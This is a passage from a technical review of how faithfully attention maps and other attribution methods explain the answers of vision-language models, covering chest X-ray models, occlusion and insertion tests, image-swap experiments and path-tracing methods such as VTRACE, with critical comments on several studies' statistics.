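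The last test is whether attention matches what the model used. Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each patch in turn, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, and correlated the resulting occlusion map with raw attention.

| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
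| MedGemma, fully fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

LLaVA-RAD gives the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to explain, so its positive result doesn't count as a success. In the other rows, attention misleads in two different ways. MedGemma depends on the marked region more than its attention suggests. Qwen3-VL has by far the most attention inside the box, but hiding patches there has little effect. A radiologist judging by eye would probably prefer Qwen3-VL's map, although it reflects the model's answer poorly.

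The correlations are small, and their sign isn't stable. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, they were between 0.05 and 0.06 for the three MedGemma versions. Hiding single patches can also miss redundant evidence, such as an enlarged heart that covers many patches. Still, the results support the conclusion that raw attention doesn't reliably track the evidence in these models.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every LVLM whose heatmaps they tested failed at least one test, while the classifiers passed all three. However, they report classifier results only for the outlines and an insertion and deletion test, not for patch occlusion. On insertion, the DenseNet's map beat a random one by 0.024, and the LVLMs' maps differed from random by no more than that in either direction. The classifier results therefore help check that the tests can detect a signal, but they do not show that the classifiers'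 heatmaps are good.

A model can use the right region even if no heatmap shows it. CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, doesn't expose the attention needed to make a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan instead covered the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of equal size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the boxed area had a much larger effect. On PadChest, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

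### Keeping only cases where the marked region matters

If a heatmap misses a radiologist's box, either the heatmap is wrong or the model didn't use the region inside it. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by checking whether the model used the boxed region before scoring any heatmap.

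The researchers asked six LVLMs whether an X-ray showed a particular finding and kept the cases the models answered correctly. They then used RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, to remove the finding from inside the box marking it, and kept a case only if the model's answer changed. They also edited everything outside the box in two ways and required the answer to stay the same both times. In the remaining cases, the box is necessary for the answer, at least under these edits, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

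Only about 5% of attempts passed all the checks. The researchers put 6,170 questions from three datasets to six models in two modes, answering directly and reasoning step by step, and 3,940 of the roughly 74,000 attempts passed. The share ranged from 1.4% to 20.3%, depending on the model, dataset and mode. On the ImaGenome dataset, Gemma3 4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly in direct mode, but only 3.0% passed all the checks.

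The other correct answers may still have depended on the image. All the questions concern findings that the annotators had marked, so the right answer is always yes. A model that tends to say yes will get many right and rarely change its answer after an edit. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also rejects answers based on evidence that no box captures, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

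They tested 11 existing heatmap methods on the cases that passed, after turning each map into boxes. The table gives the average overlap (IoU, in percent) for six of these methods and for their own, MedFocus, when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
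| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Asking the model, then outlining what it names | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention seems to be the best existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but it covered at least 99.9% of the annotated area, and the share of its own area that was correct equalled its IoU. That happens when the boxes cover practically the whole image, so none of the 11 methods beat marking the entire image on these two datasets.

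The conversion to boxes may partly explain the low overlap, because it keeps only the top tenth of each map. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the cut-off separately for three of the methods and for each model. This raised the average overlap to 25.3% for attention from a single head, 25.8% for occlusion and 26.4% for integrated gradients. A box covering the whole image would score about 26.3%, with datasets weighted by number of cases. The tuned methods are no better than that, even though the model demonstrably needed the marked region.

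MedFocus chooses its explanation only from 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and four pairs of those regions. It blacks out each region or pair and adds up the drops in log probability across the answer's tokens. The one with the largest total becomes the explanation. If no region has much effect, MedFocus marks the whole image.

Part of MedFocus's advantage comes from its list of anatomical regions, which is taken from ImaGenome. It leads the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome but by only 1.2 on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller. In a separate check that doesn't depend on the annotations, blacking out the region MedFocus chose lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.57 for a region of the same size elsewhere.

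Overlap with a verified box is still an incomplete measure of faithfulness. The edits show that the answer depends on what is in the box, but they don't rule out that the model also uses evidence elsewhere in the image. A heatmap that also marks areas outside the box may therefore reflect the model accurately and still score lower.

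## Whether the highlighted region goes with a correct answer

A heatmap that highlights the expected part of the image can make an answer seem trustworthy. That trust is justified only if answers are correct more often when the highlighted region is plausible than when it is not. Xing and colleagues checked this by hand using their optimized masks, and later studies checked it on a larger scale using attention maps.

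### One hundred answers sorted by hand

Xing and colleagues examined heatmaps from LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian for 100 randomly chosen questions. They sorted the results by whether the answer was right and whether the highlighted region matched human intuition, an analysis they call subjective.

Whether the heatmap marked a relevant or an irrelevant region, the answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, even among counting questions put to LLaVA-1.5. In one case, the heatmap marked the right objects but the model miscounted them. In another, the model counted correctly although the heatmap marked an irrelevant part of the image.

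Whether a plausible region went with a correct answer depended on the type of question. On questions about the whole scene, all three models tended to give right answers with plausible regions. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often gave wrong answers even when the region was right. Cambrian did well at counting, but often with regions that a person wouldn't have chosen. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible regions on most question types, though this didn't necessarily make it more accurate. Xing and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model, and that right answers based on irrelevant regions may generalize poorly.

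The finding that plausibility "does not always correlate" with correctness is compatible with a strong link between the two. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 45 were right with a plausible region, 35 were wrong with an implausible one, 10 were right with an implausible one, and 10 were wrong with a plausible one. The correlation would still be 0.60. The patterns for separate question types are also uncertain, because 100 questions split across five types leaves 20 per type, and a measured rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The result for whole-scene questions partly follows from the questions themselves, since almost any region is plausible when the question is about the entire image.

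When a model answers correctly but the heatmap highlights an implausible region, the model may have used a shortcut or the heatmap may be wrong. A shortcut is realistic because, in Lan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 usually still reported an object after a black box covered it and its surroundings. Heatmap error is a particular concern for Cambrian, whose maps did worst on the deletion and insertion tests. Covering the objects Cambrian was supposed to count and checking whether its answer changed would help distinguish between the two explanations.

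A wrong answer with a plausible region is easier to interpret. The optimized mask explains the words the model actually wrote, so if the mask is faithful and marks the right objects, the model based its answer on those objects but misread them. An attention map can't support this conclusion on its own, because a region can receive attention without affecting the answer.

### Model size and vision architecture

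Xing and colleagues also asked whether the highlighted region depends more on the size of the language model or on the vision architecture. They compared three sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, and added Mini-Gemini, which uses the same language models as LLaVA-1.5 and the largest Cambrian. The HD versions of Mini-Gemini take high-resolution images and have an extra encoder. The scores appear to come from MMVP, because the scores for the models tested earlier match their MMVP results.

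| Model | Language model | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Qwen2 0.5B | 0.313 | 0.792 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2 7B | 0.305 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Qwen2 72B | 0.304 | 0.754 |
| Cambrian 3B | Phi-3 3.8B | 0.424 | 0.664 |
| Cambrian 8B | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.375 | 0.657 |
| Cambrian 13B | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.415 | 0.692 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.811 |
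| Mini-Gemini 7B | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.474 | 0.669 |
| Mini-Gemini 7B HD | Vicuna-1.5 7B | 0.478 | 0.661 |
| Mini-Gemini 13B | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.473 | 0.674 |
| Mini-Gemini 13B HD | Vicuna-1.5 13B | 0.471 | 0.671 |

The researchers' significance test gave p = 0.0008 for vision architecture and p = 0.121 for language-model size. They conclude that a larger language model mainly changes how the answer is phrased, while a different vision architecture changes where the model looks.

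The paper doesn't specify which quantity was tested. If it was the deletion and insertion scores, the test can't support a conclusion about where the highlighted region is. These scores measure how well a map explains a model, so two models can have identical scores with maps that mark opposite corners of the image, or different scores with identical maps.

The p-values wouldn't settle the matter even if the test had measured location. A p-value of 0.121 means the data didn't clearly show an effect of size, not that there is none. The contrast between the two p-values is also weaker than it looks. If both came from simple comparisons, the estimated effects would be about 3.4 and 1.6 standard errors from zero. With equal standard errors and independent estimates, a test of the difference between the effects would give p = 0.20.

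The choice of models also makes the comparison harder. The three Cambrian models differ in size, but they also use language models from three different families. LLaVA-OneVision is a cleaner test of size because all three versions use Qwen2, and its insertion score falls steadily from 0.792 to 0.754 as the model grows. For vision, the cleanest comparison is between Mini-Gemini and its HD version, which differ by less than 0.01 on both scores. The large differences are between model families, which also differ in their training data.

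The better evidence for the claim about size is the example images in which models of different sizes phrase their answers differently but have similar heatmaps. To test the claim properly, researchers could correlate the heatmaps of the 0.5B and 72B models on the same images and compare the result with the correlation between two models that share a language model but have different encoders.

Xing and colleagues also observed that Cambrian tends to use the whole image while LLaVA-OneVision focuses on details. Only LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered whether people in a picture were facing the front or the back. They link the difference in focus to the architectures, since Cambrian merges four encoders and LLaVA-OneVision processes close-up crops. Some of the difference could come from the mask search, which adds a region only if it improves the score by more than a fixed penalty. Blurring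 the image lowers the probability of Cambrian's answers the most, so its score can change more and more regions may improve it enough to exceed the penalty.

### Attention to the evidence behind wrong answers

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) uses raw attention instead of optimized masks. The researchers used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer, and compared the attention each layer gives to patches inside and outside the boxes.

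Early layers mostly attend to the text. Later layers attend more to the image and concentrate on the evidence, even when the answer is wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right text, but its answer connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training data.

This shows that attention often reaches the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong, but not that attention is the same for right and wrong answers. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared attention to the annotated region with attention to background areas of the same size. The results for correct and incorrect answers overlapped, so in that test, attending to the right region was not enough to make the answer correct.

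Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mind's Eye*, using visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding. Their attention analysis suggests that models can find the relevant answer region but don't reason reliably about what is in it, although the paper also lists misdirected attention among the causes of errors. The best models solved fewer than 50% of the puzzles, compared with 80% for people.

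If models find the evidence but fail to use it, making it more visible should help. Liu and colleagues tested this by darkening the rest of the image. They used 100 examples to find the tenth of a model's layers whose attention best matched the boxes, averaged the attention from those layers, and smoothed it into a map $e$ with values between 0 and 1. They then multiplied each pixel $I$ by a brightness factor:

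$$\hat I = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

A pixel with $e = 1$ is unchanged, and one with $e = 0$ drops to half its brightness. The model then answers the question using the edited image.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four datasets about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics.

| Model | Original image | Evidence highlighted | Source of the highlighted region |
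|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 38.5 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 49.4 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 78.4 | Same model |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 75.8 | Same model |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 61.2 | Same model |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 75.3 | Same model |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 79.3 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 79.3 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |

Every model improved, but for half of them the region came from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, because extracting their own attention used too much memory. These four results, which include the largest gain, show that a region taken from another model helps, but not that LLaVA-NeXT or InternVL3.5 were already attending to the right region.

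The prompt changed along with the image, adding an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could raise the number of exact matches, since the answers to these questions are usually words in the picture. Liu and colleagues found that instructing models to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by less than one point, but the wording of their prompt was different. A fairer control would keep the new prompt and highlight a random region, because even random close-ups corrected many errors in *AnswerMap*'s test.

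### Is sharp attention a sign of a right answer?

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested the idea that an answer is more reliable when attention is concentrated. Their VLM Reliability Probe is a set of measurements that they applied to LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For each answer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens to get a distribution $m$ over the image patches, and computed its entropy:

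$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

The entropy is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. The researchers also counted the separate areas of strong attention besides the main one.

Across 3,090 cases, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 with the number of extra areas (−0.034 to 0.036). Any linear relationship in the pooled data is therefore very weak at most.

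However, neither measure accounts for where the attention falls, so attention concentrated on the wrong object gets the same score as attention concentrated on the right one. The near-zero correlations are good evidence against judging an answer by how sharp its map looks, but they don't show whether attention to the right region predicts a correct answer.

Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide a relationship between attention and accuracy. Mann and colleagues found that about 15% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers on POPE had attention tightly focused on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair. About 22% of the right answers had scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. If focused attention went with 90% accuracy on object questions and 60% on scene questions,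 and scattered attention with 60% and 90%, both would go with 75% accuracy in an equal mix, even though attention is informative within each type of question.

A classifier trained on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 could partly separate right from wrong answers on POPE, with an AUC of 0.725. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers pass on, reached 0.956.

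The advantage of hidden states is less consistent on other benchmarks. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), compared the hidden-state classifier with the model's own confidence on VQAv2 and TextVQA, and the classifier was better in only three of six comparisons. The two papers also report different scores for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other, so the POPE results are safer to rely on.

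Mann and colleagues also covered the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features from the image but doesn't indicate whether the model will interpret them correctly.

The drop in accuracy shows that the covered patches contained useful information. It would have to be larger than the drop from covering a random 30% of patches to show that attention had picked out especially useful ones, and Mann and colleagues report no such control. The drop also doesn't establish that the exact attention weights matter. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the learned attention weights with preset values, such as random noise, and performance was similar or better on most datasets. The two results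 are compatible because covering a patch removes its content, while changing the weights still lets the content through.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

Attention can be necessary for an answer without predicting whether the answer is right. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 yes/no questions about objects. It attends to the right object in 98 cases but misreads it in 28 of them. It guesses the other two answers and gets one right.

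| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the object | 70 | 28 |
| Attention elsewhere | 1 | 1 |

Attention was on the object for 70 of the 71 right answers and 28 of the 29 wrong ones, so its correlation with correctness is only 0.07. Yet if covering the objects left the model guessing, accuracy would fall from 71% to about 50%. The correlation is low because attention is almost always on the object, whether or not the model interprets it correctly. If the model often missed the object, attention would predict correctness much better, so the same measure could be informative for one model or task and almost useless for another.

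The models' structure helps explain why one of the two steps can succeed when the other fails. In each layer, after attention has updated a token's vector, a feed-forward network transforms that vector separately from those of other tokens, and an attention map doesn't show this part of the computation. Mann and colleagues tracked the gap between the correct word's score and that of its closest competitor. At the layer where image information had the most effect, feed-forward networks accounted for 48% to 82% of the change in this gap, depending on the model.

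In one example from Mann and colleagues, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar. It answered "No", although its attention was sharply focused on the dog, which had a red collar. Applying the logit lens to each layer showed the score for "Yes" rising until about layer 10 and then falling by layer 14. In another example, LLaVA-1.5 counted four baseball players with 92% confidence when there were three. Its attention formed three separate areas, which Mann and colleagues take as a sign that it had found all three players. The number of areas alone doesn't prove this, because some of them may not have been on a player.

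*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of both steps. Its benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of images that differ in the colour, position or presence of objects, and models must find and explain the differences. In "perceptual blindness", the attention map shows almost nothing where the images differ, and the model guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the attention is on the right place but the model describes it wrongly. The paper illustrates the two types by comparing attention maps with TAM maps, but neither kind of map establishes that the model used the marked region.

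Their scores for 12 models are less direct evidence of dissociation. GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5% of pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% for the faithfulness of its reasoning. Lv and colleagues treat the gap as a mismatch between perception and reasoning, but much of it could come from incomplete perception. Detecting that something has changed is easier than identifying every change, and GLM-4.5V scored only 69.6% for naming the types of object that had changed. "Faithfulness" also has a different meaning here, because the score measures whether the explanation agrees with the images, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

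Steering a model's attention to the right place tests more directly whether finding the evidence is enough. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that shifts attention towards the target while the model answers, which corrects some errors but not all. When the target is very small, its visual tokens may already have lost the necessary detail, and extra attention can't recover it. Language priors can also outweigh the image, as when a model defaults to "red" for a fire hydrant or "white" for a tablecloth. In other cases, the model's initial confidence in a wrong option is so high that the correct option gains probability but doesn't overtake it within the method's six steps.

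## Long answers, where the image acts through words already written

Most of the heatmaps so far show which parts of the image the model used while writing a given word. In a long answer, the model may have used the image much earlier. It can read a number off a chart in its first sentence and use only the written number in its last sentence. A heatmap for the last word can then be blank, even though the image determined that word.

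### A number read early and used late

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describes a bar chart: "Sales were 35 in 2022, 40 in 2023 and 60 in 2024. Growth in 2024 was therefore 50%." It gives "50" a probability of 0.97. If a researcher blurs the chart but keeps the earlier words, the probability is still 0.96, because the model can calculate the growth from the 40 and 60 already in the text. The log-likelihood ratio is 0.01, so there is almost no effect for a heatmap to show. The same blur lowers the probability of "40" from 0.90 to 0.05, a log-likelihood ratio of 2.89.

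We can trace the influence back by giving each link a weight for how much the later item draws on the earlier one. The link from each bar to its own number has a weight of 1. The links from "40" and "60" to "50" each have a weight of 0.5, while the link from "35" to "50" has a weight of 0.02. The influence along a path is the product of its weights, and a region's total influence is the sum over its paths.

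| Region | Directly to "50" | Through a written number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 bar | 0.01 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2023 bar | 0.01 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2024 bar | 0.01 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Chart title | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

A heatmap for the final token alone ranks the title first, but one that also traces the image's influence through the words already written ranks the two bars that the growth figure is based on highest.

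A single map for the whole answer wouldn't be blank, because crucial-token selection would keep "35", "40" and "60". But it would mark the 2022 bar about as strongly as the others, although the growth figure doesn't depend on it.

The image affects earlier words in two ways. It determines which words the model writes, and it changes the vectors at their positions, which take in image information through attention. Blurring the image while keeping the text removes that information from the vectors, but the numbers already written stay in the text.

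### From the image to the question to the answer

Blocking attention between groups of tokens shows which route information takes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues did this for four LLaVA models in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR 2025). They used six types of question about photographs, with answers of a single word or phrase. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

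In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking the last position's attention to the image hardly changed the answer's probability for most question types. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types. The image information evidently enters the question's tokens first, then passes from them to the last position.

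The early drop came mostly from patches outside the objects in the question, and the later one mostly from patches containing those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first collects general information about the scene and then the relevant details. This may help explain why GLIMPSE's maps improved when early layers had less weight.

Blocking only nine layers leaves the direct route open in the others. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also blocked this route in every layer at once. They used pairs of images that differed only in one small region, which changed the correct answer from yes to no. For each pair, they measured how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" differed between the two images.

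Cutting the final token off from all visual tokens left at least 92% of the gap in all three models tested. Cutting the text after the image off from the visual tokens left only 24–56%. Cutting the final token off from that text, in the layers where the final token takes over the answer, left 32–73%. The information therefore reached the final token through the text.

In both studies, that text came from the prompt rather than from the model. Generated words could carry image information in the same way, since the model processes them with the same layers, but these experiments don't test that.

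### Attention to the image, one word at a time

In their main test for *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) paired a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle. The model had to write "The fruit in the image is ..." and then "The answer to the math puzzle is ...". For each token it generated, they measured how much attention went to the image, the puzzle, the instructions and the earlier words. They subtracted each group's average over the dataset so that a token with constantly high attention wouldn't dominate.

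Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name and fell at the puzzle's answer. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the pattern reversed too. With two questions about one chart, attention to the image rose at each answer. But the models had to give only the two answers, so they had no written-out readings from the chart to reuse, and the result doesn't show that a model would look at the chart again before writing "50" in the sales example.

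The researchers then blocked attention to the image at different moments. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

| Attention to the image | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Blocked at the name, for the current token only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Blocked at the name, for all tokens after the image | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
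| Blocked only during "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

When only the current token loses access to the image, image information can still reach it through the tokens in between. Blocking that route too lowered the scores of both 7B models by another 18 points. The smallest model did better under this stricter block, because the milder one more often led it to deny that there was a fruit or to copy a noun from the puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Some answers were still correct under the stricter block. LLaVA-OneVision 7B often guessed "apple" or "banana", and the Qwen models sometimes recovered the right fruit later in the sentence.

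The direct route matters much more here than in the yes/no judgements. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues note the same contrast with earlier work on identifying objects. Indirect influence therefore probably affects heatmaps of object names less than it affects heatmaps of conclusions.

Attention to earlier generated words rose steadily through the answer. When Gupta and colleagues blocked this attention, LLaVA-OneVision 7B got stuck repeating "the fruit", and the share of responses that named any fruit fell from 93.8% to 25.9%. Models clearly need their own earlier words, but this test can't show how much they need them for the image information they carry and how much just to finish a sentence.

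### When the image changes but the text stays

Replacing the image partway through an answer tests how much a model relies on the words it has already written. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then swapped it for a similar image with a different correct answer. They kept the reasoning, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and had the model continue. Their method, VisualSwap, uses 800 image pairs, mostly from mathematics benchmarks.

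The table shows percent accuracy on the new image. "Thinking" variants are trained in long reasoning, unlike "Instruct" variants. In the last column, a user asks the model to check the image again, instead of the model appearing to decide this itself.

| Qwen3-VL model | No earlier reasoning | Swap, model "checks" | Swap, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
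| 235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 models did worse after the swap, by up to 60 points. The results were similar or worse when the researchers swapped the image at a point where the model had written such a sentence unprompted. Keeping more of the earlier reasoning lowered accuracy further. The user's request raised attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. Doubling the attention weights on the image improved the 8B Thinking model from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention is part of the cause.

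Images don't normally change while a model is answering, so it is usually reasonable for the model to rely on what it has already written. The swap shows whether the model follows the image or its own text when they conflict, but not how often relying on the text causes mistakes in ordinary use. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also examined mistakes that models made without a swap. The rate at which four Qwen3-VL models corrected themselves was 18 to 26 points lower when the faulty reasoning stayed in context than when they were asked again without it.

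Using VisualSwap's image pairs, they also tested which parts of the old reasoning matter. Across 16 models, deleting the sentences that contained observations and deductions, rather than the same amount of other text, raised the share of answers that fitted the new image by 44 points and lowered the share that fitted the old image by 63 points. Deleting only the stated final answer barely changed the models' preferences. The written evidence carries the old image's influence, as "40" and "60" do in the sales example.

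Fan and colleagues then blocked five Qwen models from attending to the old reasoning when they answered again. Answers that fitted the old image fell from 39% to 4%, and answers that fitted the new one rose from 35% to 54%. Answers that fitted neither rose from about 26% to 43%. The models had answered all of these questions correctly without the old reasoning, so blocking the text evidently causes some errors itself.

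Written observations can also mislead a model when the image stays the same. In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found contradictory statements about the same visual detail in 42% of reasoning texts from four models. Later observations were no more accurate than earlier ones. The researchers then took one correct and one incorrect statement from a model's own reasoning and added both at the end, before it answered. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct statement came last and 20.9% when the incorrect one did.

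When an unrelated statement replaced the second statement, the answer followed the first, so the model hadn't simply lost track of the first statement. Telling the model that its statements disagreed, without saying which was right, raised accuracy from 20.9% to 66.6%. A single heatmap of the whole reasoning can therefore mix a correct look that the model later ignored with the mistaken look that decided its answer.

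The Princeton senior thesis *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026) compares attention in the Thinking and Instruct variants of Qwen3-VL. The Thinking variants attend to the image more but less precisely, and mostly while they are reasoning, so a heatmap of the final answer alone would miss most of that attention. The amount of attention consistently separated right answers from wrong ones, but its spatial precision didn't.

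### Which heatmaps miss the earlier words

Raw attention, DEX-AR and WISH start from the links between a word's own position and the image, so they measure only the direct route from the image to that word. TAM subtracts the maps of earlier words, which removes their influence rather than tracing it.

Attention Rollout and T-MM pass relevance through the layers and can follow image information that an earlier word's vector absorbed, but they can't explain why the model wrote "40". The model chooses each word in a separate step. After that step, "40" is another input, and the relevance due to the word itself stays assigned to it.

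EAGLE and the optimized masks edit the image, so they capture both its direct effect on a word and any effect carried by the vectors of earlier words. They miss the image's effect on which earlier words were chosen, because they hold those words fixed. GLIMPSE and DEX-AR can add up the maps for all the words in an answer. The combined map highlights the bars again but doesn't show which readings the conclusion used.

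### Adding up every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues designed VTRACE to follow influence through the reasoning. It first gives every pair of tokens a direct weight:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\max\big(0,\;\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}\cdot\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\big)}{\lVert\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention from the later token $j$ to the earlier token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The vector $\tilde f_i$ is token $i$'s contribution minus the average contribution of tokens of its type (image or text). $\Delta_j$ is the total change that attention makes to token $j$'s vector. The weight is high when token $i$ moves that vector in the direction of $\Delta_j$.

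The method divides all the weights by the largest one and adds up the paths of every length:

$$R = \widehat W + \widehat W^2 + \widehat W^3 + \dots = (I-\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

$\widehat W$ contains the direct links, $\widehat W^2$ contains the paths through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum is finite because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In the sales example, the sum gives the totals in the table. To score a token, VTRACE multiplies the token's total influence on the words being explained by 1 plus the influence it receives from earlier tokens.

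In one example, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap, and the reasoning contained words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct links ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all the paths ranked it 2nd. In a broader analysis, the image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer when only direct links were counted, compared with 8.5% for all paths. A larger share isn't by itself evidence of faithfulness, because longer paths tend to move credit back towards the input.

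Yuan, Wang and colleagues used insertion and deletion tests on Qwen3-VL 8B. They blurred or restored image patches and measured the probability of the model's whole response, including its reasoning. IFR uses direct links between tokens, and FlashTrace follows influence back for a limited number of steps. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

| Method | MMStar | MathVista | MathVerse |
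|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.584 / 0.394 | 0.624 / 0.384 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.599 / 0.358 | 0.610 / 0.360 |
| IFR | 0.539 / 0.409 | 0.591 / 0.363 | 0.640 / 0.345 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.600 / 0.354 | 0.644 / 0.341 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 / 0.352 | 0.662 / 0.311 | 0.684 / 0.296 |

VTRACE also had the best scores on the three other benchmarks. Without the indirect paths, its average insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and its deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.362, which is about level with the other methods. VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second per response. The gap between insertion and deletion is harder to interpret than in other studies, because the scoring lets the deletion curve only fall and the insertion curve only rise. This would improve even a random map's scores on both tests.

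Because the method averages the weights over layers before combining them, it can count paths in which a word passes on image information in an earlier layer than it received it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss important regions that the reasoning doesn't clearly mention.

The tests don't check whether VTRACE finds the evidence behind a conclusion, because they keep the written reasoning fixed and score the whole response. In the sales example, blurring the 2022 bar would lower the probability of "35" and count as a success, although "50" doesn't depend on that bar. A better test would change the image and have the model answer again. With the 2023 bar redrawn at 48, a model that relied on it should write "48" and then "25%", while redrawing the 2022 bar should leave the growth figure at 50%.
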